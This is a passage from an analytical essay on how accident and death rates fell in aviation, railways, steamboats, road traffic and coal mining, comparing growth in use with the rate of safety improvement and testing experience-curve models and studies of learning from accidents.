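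Deaths per boarding rose in 2025, while fatal accidents per departure fell. By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4, and the rate per million departures fell from 0.27 to 0.11. But the average fatal accident killed 97 people, up from 30 the year before, so deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78. The Air India crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and without it the death rate would have fallen to about 25 per billion. ICAO's death count includes the 19 people killed on the ground, who were not passengers.

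IATA also publishes a "fatality risk" that works like Barnett's death risk per flight. It rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, mainly because the fatal accidents killed a much larger share of the people on board. The number of fatal accidents only rose from seven to eight, but multiplying each risk by the number of flights gives the equivalent of about two crashes without survivors in 2024 and between six and seven in 2025.

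Deaths per boarding is the better measure for a passenger because it includes the chance of surviving an accident. Fatal accidents per departure changes less when one large aircraft crashes, so it may show sooner whether airlines are preventing accidents. Comparing the two shows whether a bad year had more fatal accidents or only more deaths per accident.

### Differences between countries

Barnett divides countries into three groups by the safety of their airlines. For 2018–22, the safest group included the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, Canada and Australia. The second included India, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Turkey, and the third contained all other countries. Group membership changed slightly between the two periods in the table.

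| Group | Boardings per death, 2008–17 | Boardings per death, 2018–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 33 million | about 80 million |
| Intermediate | 7.4 million | about 80 million |
| Higher risk | 1.2 million | about 2.2 million |

In 2018–22, the risk in the third group was 36.5 times that in the first. Even so, the third group's risk in 2008–17 was about the same as the world average twenty years earlier.

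The figure of 1 per 80 million rests on very few accidents. The two safer groups had 153 passenger deaths in 2018–22, and 123 of those were in a single China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, the risk for the two groups combined would have been about 1 per 400 million. The second group, which did not include China, had at most 30 deaths. A Jeju Air crash in South Korea in December 2024 then killed 175 passengers, and the Air India crash killed 241 passengers and crew six months later. At one death per 80 million boardings, the whole world's traffic would take more than six years to produce as many deaths as these two crashes. The second group was probably never as safe as the first, and much of its apparent elevenfold improvement since 2008–17 must have been luck.

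Barnett also changed the groups after seeing the results. China had been in the middle group, but its risk in 2008–17 was 1 per 80 million, so he moved it to the safest one. He did the same with Eastern European countries, whose airlines had no passenger deaths in the decade. The middle group's risk then rose from 1 per 10.9 million to 1 per 7.4 million, although no airline had become more dangerous. Sorting countries by their results makes each group more uniform, but it also widens the gaps between the groups, because a country that had a lucky decade goes into the safest one.

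Few passengers face a risk close to the world average for deaths per boarding. Together, the figures for 2018–22 imply that the third group had about a seventh of the world's boardings and about 85 per cent of the deaths. The world average was therefore about six times the rate in the safer countries and about a sixth of the rate in the third group.

The average can also hide opposite trends. Barnett (2019) compared the death risk per flight in 2000–07 and 2008–15. The risk fell by 55 per cent in the richest countries and 60 per cent in the middle group, but rose by 14 per cent in the poorest. The world figure fell by only 14 per cent. If each group's share of flights had been the same in 2000–07 as in 2008–15, those three changes would have cut the world risk by more than a fifth. The actual fall was smaller because a growing share of flights was in riskier countries. Such a shift could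 raise the world average even if the risk fell in every country.

The apparent deterioration in poorer countries depends on the dates and unit used. Over full decades, the death rate in the higher-risk countries fell from 1 per 400,000 boardings in 1998–2007 to 1 per 1.2 million in 2008–17. The worldwide rate fell by about the same proportion, so these countries became safer but did not catch up.

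A regional average can combine very different risks for different types of aircraft. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives Africa a fatality risk of 1.83 per million flights for 2021–25, compared with 0.01 for Europe. All of the African risk came from turboprops, the smaller propeller aircraft that serve many short routes. The absence of deaths on African jets is weak evidence that they were safe, because they made fewer than three million flights in those five years and had accidents at more than five times the world rate for jets. Worldwide, the fatality risk was 0.77 per million flights for turboprops and 0.04 for jets.

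It is also harder to learn the causes of accidents where the risk is highest. Between 2019 and 2023, countries completed 63 per cent of the accident reports that international rules require, but only 19 per cent in Africa.

### American airlines from 1930 to the jet age

Barnett's series begins when airlines were already carrying hundreds of millions of passengers, but American figures per passenger-mile go back to the years when traffic was growing fastest. Time's *AERONAUTICS* calculated from the accidents of early 1930 that someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled aircraft might expect to die in the 282nd year, or about one death per 2.8 million miles. On other flights, such as sightseeing and flying lessons, death would come in the 36th year, so even then the rate depended heavily on which flights it included.

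Time (1940) gives passenger-miles per passenger death for the rest of the decade.

| Year | Passenger-miles per death (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 22 |
| 1934 | 11 |
| 1935 | 21 |
| 1936 | 10 |
| 1937 | 12 |
| 1938 | 22 |
| 1939 | 82 |

Flying was much safer in 1933 than in early 1930, but the death rate then showed no lasting improvement until 1939, when airlines flew 733 million passenger-miles and nine passengers died. Traffic grew by 25 per cent a year between 1933 and 1939. Multiplying traffic by the death rate gives about 7 deaths in 1933, 40 in 1936 and 9 in 1939. The decline rate, d, would be zero if measured from 1933 to 1938 but 22 per cent if measured from 1933 to 1939, so the 1930s alone are too short to give a reliable figure.

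Pooling the seven years gives about 146 deaths in 2.7 billion passenger-miles, or one per 19 million. For comparison, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 499 deaths in 1960 and 146 in 1970. Domestic airlines flew 31.1 billion passenger-miles in 1960 and 108.4 billion in 1970, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Together the two years had one death per 216 million passenger-miles. The middle of the first period is 1936 and the average of the two later years is 1965, which makes the interval 29 years:

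g = ln(69,800 ÷ 388) ÷ 29 = 0.179, or 17.9 per cent a year

d = ln(216 ÷ 18.6) ÷ 29 = 0.085, or 8.5 per cent a year

The figures in the first line are average yearly passenger-miles in millions. Deaths rose from about 21 a year to more than 300, although the death rate per passenger-mile fell almost twelvefold. The rate probably fell a little faster than this, because the later deaths include crew, people on the ground and people on international flights, while the mileage covers only domestic passengers. Removing a quarter of the later deaths would raise d by one percentage point.

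The risk fell fastest as jets took over. In 1960 and 1965 together, American airlines had 26 fatal accidents in 2.7 billion aircraft-miles. In 1970 and 1975 they had 11 in 5.2 billion. Fatal accidents per aircraft-mile fell by 15 per cent a year, while aircraft-miles grew by 6.6 per cent a year. Four sample years are too few to measure the decline precisely, but *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) also found that the death risk per flight on the main American domestic airlines fell to 1 in 11 million in 1977–86, a tenth of its level in the early 1960s.

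Later aircraft had even lower fatal accident rates. Airbus reports that over the past ten years, the generation of jets introduced from 1980, which have electronic cockpit displays, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The generation introduced from 1988, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe flying limits, had 0.04. The difference was largest for accidents in which pilots lost control in flight, which these computers are meant to prevent. Fatal accidents of this type were 91 per cent less frequent in the later generation.

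Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of the newer generation's flights. Newer jets may also be more likely to fly for well-run airlines in safer countries, which would lower their accident rate regardless of their design. Each generation also became safer during its years in service, so something besides the original design must have helped. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, pilot training and the work of safety agencies contributed, but his studies measure the trend without testing its causes.

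### Growth and decline

Passenger numbers rose from 310 million in 1970, a figure quoted on the blog Deeshaa's *Air travel is incredibly safe* (2025), to about 5 billion in 2025, according to ICAO. The decline rate uses the first and last periods in Barnett's series, whose midpoints are 47.5 years apart:

g = ln(5,000 ÷ 310) ÷ 55 = 0.051, or 5.1 per cent a year

d = ln(13.7 ÷ 0.35) ÷ 47.5 = 0.077, or 7.7 per cent a year

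Deaths declined because the risk fell faster than traffic grew, but most of the decline came after the 1990s. At the 1968–77 risk, about 890 passengers would have died in 1970. Paul Hayes, of the aviation data company Cirium, gives average yearly deaths and the death rate for later periods. Multiplying the two gives the number of passengers in the last column.

| Period | Passengers killed per year | Passengers carried per death (millions) | Passengers per year (billions) |
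|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | about 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2000–09 | 680 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 2010–19 | 304 | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| 2020–24 | 137 | 27 | 3.7 |

Hayes' recent death rates are lower than Barnett's, partly because the periods differ and possibly because Hayes counts only accidents. Both sets of rates fell rapidly. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, the most in seven years but still well under half the usual number in the 1990s.

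From 1970 to the 1990s, passenger numbers grew by about 7 per cent a year and the risk per boarding fell by almost as much, which kept deaths near 1,000 a year. From the 1990s to the 2010s, passenger growth slowed to 3.9 per cent a year while the risk per boarding fell faster, by 9.8 per cent a year, and deaths fell by 70 per cent.

| Series | Harm and exposure | g, per cent a year | d, per cent a year |
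|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1933–39 to 1960 and 1970 | Deaths per passenger-mile | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| World, 1970 to the 1990s | Passenger deaths per boarding | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| World, 1990s to 2010–19 | Passenger deaths per passenger carried | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| World, about 1970 to the 2020s | Passenger deaths per boarding | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| World jets, 2006–15 to 2016–25 | Fatal accidents per departure | 2.0 | 9.2 |

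Departures have grown more slowly than passengers because aircraft have become larger and fuller. Airbus's count of jet flights grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1975 and 2025, from 8.3 million to 35.2 million. Jet flights had grown by 15 per cent a year in the decade before 1975, as airlines replaced their propeller aircraft.

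## How the fall in accident rates compares with the growth in use

The table gives how fast use grew (g) and how fast the death or accident rate fell (d), both in per cent a year. It also gives g − d, the yearly growth in the number of deaths or accidents. That number rises when the ratio d/g is below 1 and falls when the ratio is above 1.

| Series | Harm and exposure | g | d | d/g | g − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
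| Steamboats, 1825–29 to 1848–52 | Explosions per person-mile | 12.8 | 6.7 | 0.5 | +6.1 |
| Steamboats, 1848–52 to 1856–60 | Explosions per person-mile | 6.0 | 18.7 | 3.1 | −12.7 |
| British land boilers, 1860s to 1890s | Explosions per boiler-year | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | −3.1 |
| French land boilers, 1860s to 1880s | Explosions per boiler-year | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | +3.3 |
| British railways, 1852–56 to 1877–81 | Passenger deaths per journey | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0.4 | +4.3 |
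| British railways, 1877–81 to 1897–1901 | Passenger deaths per journey | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2.3 | −4.0 |
| American railways, 1890 to 1910 | Passenger deaths per passenger-mile | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| American railways, 1970–79 to 2001–10 | Passenger deaths per passenger-mile | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| American airlines, 1933–39 to 1960 and 1970 | Deaths per passenger-mile | 17.9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | +9.4 |
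| World airlines, 1970 to the 1990s | Passenger deaths per boarding | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| World airlines, 1990s to 2010–19 | Passenger deaths per passenger carried | 3.9 | 9.8 | 2.5 | −5.9 |

The steamboat rows split the data of Langlois and colleagues around the 1852 law. The later American railway row uses yearly figures from Savage's *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes* (2013), which lists 120 passenger deaths in 100 billion passenger-miles for 1970–79 and 69 in 165 billion for 2001–10.

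Harm rose in six rows and fell in five. It rose in every row with g above 6 per cent and fell in every row with g below 4 per cent. Steamboats after 1852 are the only case in which harm fell while use grew by more than 4 per cent a year. The two ratios of 0.9 are too close to 1 for the difference between g and d to mean much.

Changing the unit of exposure adds the same amount to g and d, which changes the size of the ratio but never moves it from one side of 1 to the other. The ratio also becomes very large when use hardly grows. For fatal train accidents in Britain from 1967 to 2019, the ratio is about 15, although the accident rate fell more slowly than the airline death rate did between the 1990s and the 2010s.

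### Whether growth outruns safety early on

The table has an earlier and a later row for each of steamboats, British railways, American railways and the world's airlines. In all four cases, harm grew in the earlier period and fell in the later one. Use grew more slowly in the later period in every case, while the accident rate fell faster in all but American railways, where it fell more slowly.

If the Tay Bridge disaster is excluded, the British railway ratio rises from 0.7 to 1.3 instead of from 0.4 to 2.3, and the reversal comes entirely from slower traffic growth. For airlines, either change alone would have made deaths fall. They would have fallen if traffic growth had slowed to 3.9 per cent and d had stayed at 6.6 per cent, or if d had risen to 9.8 per cent and growth had stayed at 7.2 per cent.

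Part of this pattern comes from how the cases were chosen. A technology has to grow quickly at some point to become important enough for anyone to keep accident statistics, and no technology can grow quickly forever, so g was almost certain to fall. Only the data could show whether d would hold up as growth slowed.

Road traffic is a useful further test because Brüde and Elvik chose six countries for their long traffic records. The decline rates below are from their paper, and the growth rates come from its yearly traffic figures. All rates are in per cent a year.

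| Country | Peak in deaths | g before | d before | g after | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1971 | 10.1 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Great Britain | 1966 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Netherlands | 1972 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Norway | 1970 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Sweden | 1966 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| United States | 1972 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Since the table divides each country's record at its peak in deaths, g must be larger than d before the peak and smaller after it. Growth changed more, dropping by between 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points, while d rose by at most 2.4 points and fell in Denmark and Sweden. If traffic had kept growing at its earlier pace, the later decline rate would not have been enough to reduce deaths in any of the six countries. In four of them, slower traffic growth would have been enough on its own. In Norway and the United States, deaths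 would have kept rising slowly without the faster decline.

Brüde and Elvik conclude that countries should not wait for deaths to peak without new safety policies. Their figures support this for Norway and the United States, but elsewhere slower traffic growth accounts for most of the turn from rising to falling deaths. Other researchers also disagree about whether the falling fatality rate or slower traffic growth matters more. Kopits (2004) compared more than 80 countries and found that road deaths per head first rise and then fall as income grows, which she attributes to how quickly the fatality rate declines. Gaudry (2023) attributes the peak that 18 industrial countries reached between 1970 and 1974 to changes in exposure, since the amount of road traffic per unit of economic output also peaked in those years.

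### Two models of a falling accident rate

The simplest model has the accident rate fall by a fixed share each year:

r(t) = r₀ · e^(−dt)

Here r₀ is the rate at the start and t is the number of years since then. An experience curve instead relates the rate to N, the total amount of use so far:

r = a · N^(−b)

The constant a sets the level, and b determines how much the rate falls as experience accumulates. Each doubling of N multiplies the rate by 2^(−b), so the rate halves if b = 1 and falls by about a fifth if b = 1/3.

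In the first model, flying becomes safer at the same pace however much people fly. In the second, operators and manufacturers learn from use, so the accident rate falls faster when flying grows faster, and the yearly decline shrinks when growth slows.

Under steady growth, however, it is impossible to tell the models apart. Suppose yearly use starts at E₀ and has always grown at rate g. Total past use is then N = E₀ · e^(gt) ÷ g, which also grows at rate g. Putting this into the experience curve gives:

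r = a · (E₀ ÷ g)^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

This is a fixed yearly decline with d = bg, so b = d/g. For the world's airlines between 1970 and the 1990s, a fixed decline of 6.6 per cent a year and an experience curve with b = 0.9 would produce almost the same line.

Economists have had the same problem with production costs, which experience curves were first developed to describe. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both models on 62 technologies by fitting each model to the early part of a series and checking its forecasts against later years. The experience curve's forecasts were only slightly better, because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues credit the economist Devendra Sahal with first pointing out, in 1979, that such growth makes the two models equivalent.

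Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that telling the models apart requires a precise estimate of b, and therefore data from years when experience grew quickly and years when it grew slowly. Most industries provide few such contrasts. The Second World War provided one, because military demand pushed American output up and down for reasons unrelated to costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used wartime production to separate the effects of experience and outside technical progress, and found that they had contributed about equally to lower costs.

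Cost studies also give a typical value for b. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) puts it at about 1/3, and *From Sputnik to Starship* found 0.34 for the cost of launching a kilogram into space. Most of the d/g ratios for accidents are higher, which might suggest that experience improves safety more than it reduces costs. But the economist William Nordhaus has warned that b comes out too high when a study ignores progress that would have happened anyway. If the rate falls by an extra c per cent a year for reasons unrelated to experience, then d = bg + c, and:

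d/g = b + c/g

The second term grows as g shrinks. If some of the improvement didn't depend on the amount of use, the ratio should therefore rise when growth slows, as it did for railways and airlines. Such a rise doesn't mean that people have become better at learning from experience.

The falling accident rate may also have caused some of the growth in use, because a safer railway or airline may attract more passengers. Similarly, Lafond and colleagues note that lower costs can increase production.

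### Airlines after growth slowed

We can test the models on world air travel because passenger growth slowed in the 1990s. Barnett (2019) gives deaths per boarding for 1968–77, 1988–97 and 2008–17, which are spaced twenty years apart. We can fit each model to the first two periods and check it against the third.

The experience curve requires an estimate of total past boardings. If passenger numbers grew by 12 per cent a year before 1970, the total had reached about 3.4 billion by the middle of the first period, 20 billion by the middle of 1988–97 and 66 billion by the middle of 2008–17. The total therefore grew almost sixfold in the first twenty years and 3.3-fold in the next twenty.

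| Model fitted to 1968–77 and 1988–97 | Predicted boardings per death, 2008–17 |
|---|---|
| Experience curve, b = 0.74 | 3.2 million |
| Fixed yearly decline, d = 6.6 per cent | 4.8 million |
| Actual | 7.9 million |

Both models underestimate the improvement, but the experience curve underestimates it more. The total before 1970 is a guess, although doubling it only raises the experience curve's prediction to 3.9 million. According to MIT News, Barnett has compared the trend to Moore's Law, with flying becoming roughly twice as safe each decade, which is a constant yearly decline in risk of about 7 per cent.

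A model that combines experience with a time trend does not help, because fitting it to the same three points gives a negative b, which would mean that experience had made flying more dangerous. Something else, such as better aircraft or the growth of well-run airlines, must have accelerated the decline after the 1990s.

The contrast is sharper for American airlines because their number of flights stopped growing. The table combines Savage's figures for large airlines and scheduled commuter airlines to avoid a break in the data in 1997, when regulators moved most commuter flights into the large-airline category.

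| Period | Departures (millions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–84 | 71.2 | 118 | 1.66 |
| 1988–97 | 109.0 | 76 | 0.70 |
| 2001–10 | 109.0 | 15 | 0.14 |

The midpoints of the periods are 13 years apart. Between the first two periods, departures grew by 3.3 per cent a year and the accident rate fell by 6.7 per cent a year. Between the last two, departures did not grow, but the accident rate fell by 12.5 per cent a year. Because the last period had so few accidents, the 12.5 per cent figure could be about four percentage points too high or too low.

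Experience still accumulates when traffic is flat, but each year adds a smaller percentage to the total. An experience curve therefore predicts a slower decline after the first interval, unless American airlines had already made more than 460 million departures before 1975, which would have taken about 75 years at the 1975 rate. The decline probably sped up instead. Stricter rules for commuter airlines from 1997 may explain some of this. American airlines could also learn from accidents and aircraft improvements in other countries, where traffic was still growing.

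The Dutch road figures in Brüde and Elvik support the same conclusion. If drivers had covered 50 billion kilometres before 1948, total past traffic grew by about 10 per cent a year up to 1972 and 5 per cent a year from then until 2010. The experience curve would predict that d fell by about half, from 4.6 to 2.4 per cent, but it rose to 6.1 per cent.

The evidence from British railways is less clear. Excluding the Tay Bridge disaster, the decline in the accident rate slowed from 4.9 to 4.1 per cent a year as traffic growth slowed, which is consistent with an experience curve. But given the airline and road evidence, total past use alone probably doesn't determine how quickly accident rates fall. People may still learn from experience, at a pace that depends on how they use that experience.

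### Attempts to find a general law

The British statistician R. J. Smeed proposed the best-known formula in 1949, based on road deaths in 20 countries in 1938:

D = 0.0003 · (n · p²)^(1/3)

D is the number of deaths in a year, n the number of motor vehicles and p the population. Dividing both sides by n gives deaths per vehicle:

D/n = 0.0003 · (n/p)^(−2/3)

Under Smeed's formula, with a constant population, a tenfold increase in vehicles would cut deaths per vehicle by a factor of 4.6 and roughly double total deaths. Deaths per vehicle fall at two-thirds the rate at which the number of vehicles grows (d/g = 2/3), so total deaths keep rising as long as the number of vehicles does.

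Savage's data can be used to test the formula on later American figures. For 1975, with 138 million registered vehicles and 215 million people, the formula gives about 55,600 deaths, compared with 44,525 recorded. For 2010, with 250 million vehicles and 309 million people, it gives about 86,400, more than two and a half times the actual 32,788. The formula was roughly right for 1975, but it gives a rise in deaths between 1975 and 2010, when the recorded number fell.

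The close fit that made Smeed's formula popular is also weaker evidence than it looks. The number of vehicles appears on both sides of the second equation, as the denominator of deaths per vehicle and the numerator of vehicles per person. If every country had the same number of road deaths per person, deaths per vehicle would still fall in exact proportion as vehicles per person rose, and the points on a graph would fit a curve perfectly. Borsos and colleagues later found that a country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, predicts road mortality better than its number of vehicles per person.

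Siem Oppe's model, set out in 1989 and in *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries* (1991), allows deaths to peak. It has one equation for traffic V and another for deaths per kilometre r:

V(t) = V_max ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

r(t) = r₀ · e^(−dt)

Traffic approaches a ceiling, V_max, and reaches half of it in year t₀. The constant k is the growth rate when traffic is far below the ceiling. The growth rate at any time is g = k · (1 − V/V_max), so it falls as traffic rises. Deaths peak when g has fallen to d. If k is 10 per cent and d is 5 per cent, deaths peak when traffic reaches half its ceiling, which is also when traffic is increasing by the most kilometres a year.

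Oppe found a close relationship between deaths and the yearly increase in traffic. In his fitted curves, the largest increases in traffic came just after 1970 in every country. He suggested that it takes about ten years to plan and introduce safety measures in response to traffic growth. A report from SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute where Oppe worked, went further and used psychological models of learning to treat growth and falling risk as parts of a single evolutionary process.

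Later figures do not support the claim that the yearly increase in traffic peaked around 1970. In Great Britain, traffic grew by about 11 billion kilometres a year between 1962 and 1966, when deaths were near their highest. Between 1985 and 1989 it grew by 24 billion kilometres a year, but there were about a third fewer deaths in 1989 than in 1966. The slow growth after the 1973 oil crisis seems to be why Oppe's curves wrongly show traffic nearing a ceiling.

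Brüde and Elvik's more general criticism is that Oppe fitted his curves to years on both sides of the peak, and any reasonably flexible curve fitted to such data will have a peak. Their own test used only the earlier years, but it modelled traffic poorly. British traffic growth before 1966 was so irregular that their chosen curve explained just 5 per cent of its variation, and in Norway their curve underestimated traffic in 2013 by more than a quarter. Their forecasts of deaths therefore failed partly because they forecast traffic badly, and the failures do not necessarily mean that the decline in the death rate had changed.

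Romney Duffey and John Saull proposed a law for all technologies in their book *Know the Risk* (2003). They compared error and accident rates in aviation, shipping, mining, medicine and other fields with measures of accumulated experience, such as hours worked or distance travelled. Their formula is:

r = r_min + (r₀ − r_min) · e^(−kN)

In Duffey and Saull's formula, the accident rate starts at r₀ and falls towards a minimum, r_min, that further experience cannot reduce. The constant k measures the speed of learning. Each additional million flights cuts the part of the rate above the minimum by the same percentage, whereas on an experience curve, each such cut requires the total number of past flights to double. If flights grow exponentially, the formula therefore predicts that the yearly decline will speed up until the rate approaches the minimum.

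Without a minimum risk, the formula is too optimistic for the world's airlines. Using the estimates of past boardings above, it predicts that the risk fell nearly fortyfold between 1988–97 and 2008–17, but the actual fall was sixfold. With the minimum set at the risk in 2018–22, the formula gives one death per 11 million boardings for 2008–17, much closer to the actual one per 7.9 million. But that minimum comes from later data, and the risk may well fall below it.

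Duffey and Saull supported their law by rescaling data from different industries and plotting them on one graph, where they appear to follow a common curve. After rescaling, each series starts near its highest rate and ends near its lowest, so any technology that became steadily safer would look much like the others. The graph is good evidence that many accident rates have fallen, but weak evidence that accumulated experience caused the fall.

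### Technologies that people abandoned

Every series in the comparison comes from a technology that people kept using for decades. A technology that stayed dangerous might have lost its customers before anyone could calculate how quickly its accident rate was falling, if at all. For example, regular passenger airship services ended after the British airship R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36. There were too few flights and accidents to tell whether airships were becoming safer.

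The studies of production costs have a similar bias. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of data, which excluded products that failed quickly. They noticed that output rarely fell much for any of the technologies they included.

This selection probably makes the typical fall in accident rates look too fast, but it is hard to say by how much, because danger is only one reason that people abandon a technology. Aeroplanes were also dangerous when airships disappeared, and the safety record of American airlines had not improved since 1933, so nobody in 1937 could have relied on a falling accident rate to predict which would survive. Aeroplanes survived partly because they were faster and cheaper to operate.

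People also still use some machines that remain very dangerous. Savage's figures for 2000–09 show 213 deaths per billion passenger-miles on American motorcycles, 29 times the rate for people in cars and light trucks. Even so, motorcyclists rode 195 billion passenger-miles in that decade.

American general aviation, which covers private and most other non-airline flying, stopped becoming safer but remained in use. Its death rate fell by 3.4 per cent a year between 1975 and 1999, then levelled off, at 22.1 deaths per million flight hours in 1998–2000 and 22.0 in 2008–10. Total deaths still fell by 22 per cent, because people flew 22 per cent fewer hours. Over the same years the fatal accident rate of American airlines continued to fall, although both groups used the same airspace and had the same regulator.

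The table contains only technologies that lasted, and nobody knows how many others would have had a d close to zero. This selection matters most when someone uses the table to predict the decline rate of a new technology, such as AI agents. It matters less for comparisons within one technology, such as testing whether airline safety improved more slowly once growth slowed.

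## Whether accidents themselves made operators safer

An airline may learn more from one crash than from thousands of safe flights, which might be why total past use predicts accident rates poorly. But rates could also have fallen because manufacturers built better equipment, governments made stricter rules, or richer customers paid for more safety. These explanations overlap, since a crash can lead to a new design or a new rule.

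*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reprints accident rates for eleven large American airlines. The rates ranged from 7.9 to 95.5 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, and from 1.0 to 7.8 in 1981–86. All eleven airlines improved, so something they shared, such as jet aircraft or federal rules, probably caused much of the decline. To find out whether airlines also learned from their own accidents, researchers have to compare airlines that had different accidents.

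### Airlines and railways

Haunschild and Sullivan studied US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 1,781 yearly records of individual airlines. They compared each airline's rate of accidents and less serious incidents with its record over the previous three years, giving more weight to more recent events. They allowed for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the total mileage flown by the industry.

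The number of past events had a small effect. Each additional one lowered the later rate by 0.041 events per 100,000 departures, or about 1 per cent of the average rate of 4.07. The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 types, including pilot error and faulty maintenance, and measured their variety as follows:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an airline's causes that are of type i. The result is 0 if every event had the same cause, and 1.39 if four causes were equally common. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 41 per cent of the average.

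An airline executive gave an example of how variety among accidents might help. One of his airline's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Each accident looked like carelessness on its own, but the two together led the airline to notice that its emphasis on punctual departures was making everybody hurry.

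The statistics are less convincing than the example. An airline needs several accidents to have several kinds of accident, and the number of past events and their variety had a correlation of 0.82. Once the model included variety, the number of past events no longer had a significant effect. Chance is another difficulty, because an airline that has just had three unusually bad years will probably do better afterwards even if it has learned nothing.

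Variety seemed to help only airlines that flew few types of aircraft. At airlines with mixed fleets, the rate of accidents and incidents fell as the whole industry flew more miles. These airlines may have learned from other airlines' experience, but the industry's total mileage rises every year, so its apparent effect would also include the effects of better aircraft and stricter regulation.

Railways provide better evidence of learning from others. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) studied accident costs at the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railroads when it was far above or below that level.

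Dahlin and Baum returned to the same industry and years in a 2025 book chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, and found that railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. The lessons reached the railroads through recommendations from outside agencies and through regulation. Outside rules may therefore be one way companies learn from accidents, as well as a competing explanation for the fall in accident rates.

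### Coal mines after a death

American coal mining has many more operators and many more deaths than the airline industry. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) analysed fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006. Its sample had 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU, Madsen's university. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) followed underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and separated single deaths from disasters, which it defined as accidents that killed at least five people.

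| Study | Earlier event | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen | Fatal accident at the same mine | Fatal accidents about 85% less likely for two years |
| Madsen | Minor accident at the same mine | Fatal accidents 7% less likely for one year |
| Madsen | Fatal accident at another American mine | Fatal accidents 2.5 to 3% less likely |
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Death at the same mine | Lesser accidents down 14%, no significant change in severe ones |
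| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Disaster at another mine in the same state | Deaths down 80% and lesser accidents down 18% in the second year |

The two studies reach different results about what happens after a death at the same mine. Madsen's 85 per cent is probably based on very few accidents. He estimates that an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so 938 mines would have only seven or eight in total over two years. Mines that have already had a fatal accident are probably larger than average and would have somewhat more, but a few chance events could still change the result considerably.

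Madsen found that the effect began to fade after two years and disappeared after about five. He suggested staff turnover as a reason, since 37 per cent of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only a tenth of those who were at the mine during the accident will still be there five years later.

Lessons that fade so quickly cannot explain a long decline in the accident rate. Even if the full 85 per cent reduction lasted five years, it would cover only five years in every 250 and lower an average mine's long-run rate by less than 2 per cent. The death rate of American coal miners fell by about 96 per cent between 1900 and 2013, according to Gowrisankaran and colleagues. If accidents caused much of that fall, their lessons must have lasted in some other form, such as equipment, training or law.

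The small effect on other mines could prevent far more accidents. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year in Madsen's data, so a 2.5 per cent reduction would prevent about one a year. At an average mine, an 85 per cent reduction would prevent about 0.003 a year. But a 2.5 per cent effect is hard to distinguish from a general improvement in mining. Madsen found that the effect grew stronger three or four years after an accident, which BYU attributes to tighter regulation.

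Gowrisankaran and colleagues also show that mines became safer after a disaster, though their operators did not necessarily learn anything new. Coal output per hour of work fell by 11 per cent at other mines in the state, and the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41 per cent. The researchers valued the extra safety at $1.93 per hour worked and the lost output at $4.84. Operators apparently already knew how to prevent more accidents but were unwilling to pay for it until a disaster made another accident look more expensive. Disasters of this size are rare, so the estimates depend on a handful.

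Both studies found a larger effect after worse accidents. In Madsen's estimates, about 26 minor accidents at a mine in a year would produce the same reduction as one fatal accident, assuming that their effects multiply. Among airlines, though, more severe past events preceded lower accident and incident rates at those with few types of aircraft, but higher rates at those with mixed fleets.

### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

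The largest claims for learning from failure come from rocketry. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) concluded that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. After one year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, they would lose half the knowledge from a failure in six years and half that from a success in under eight months.

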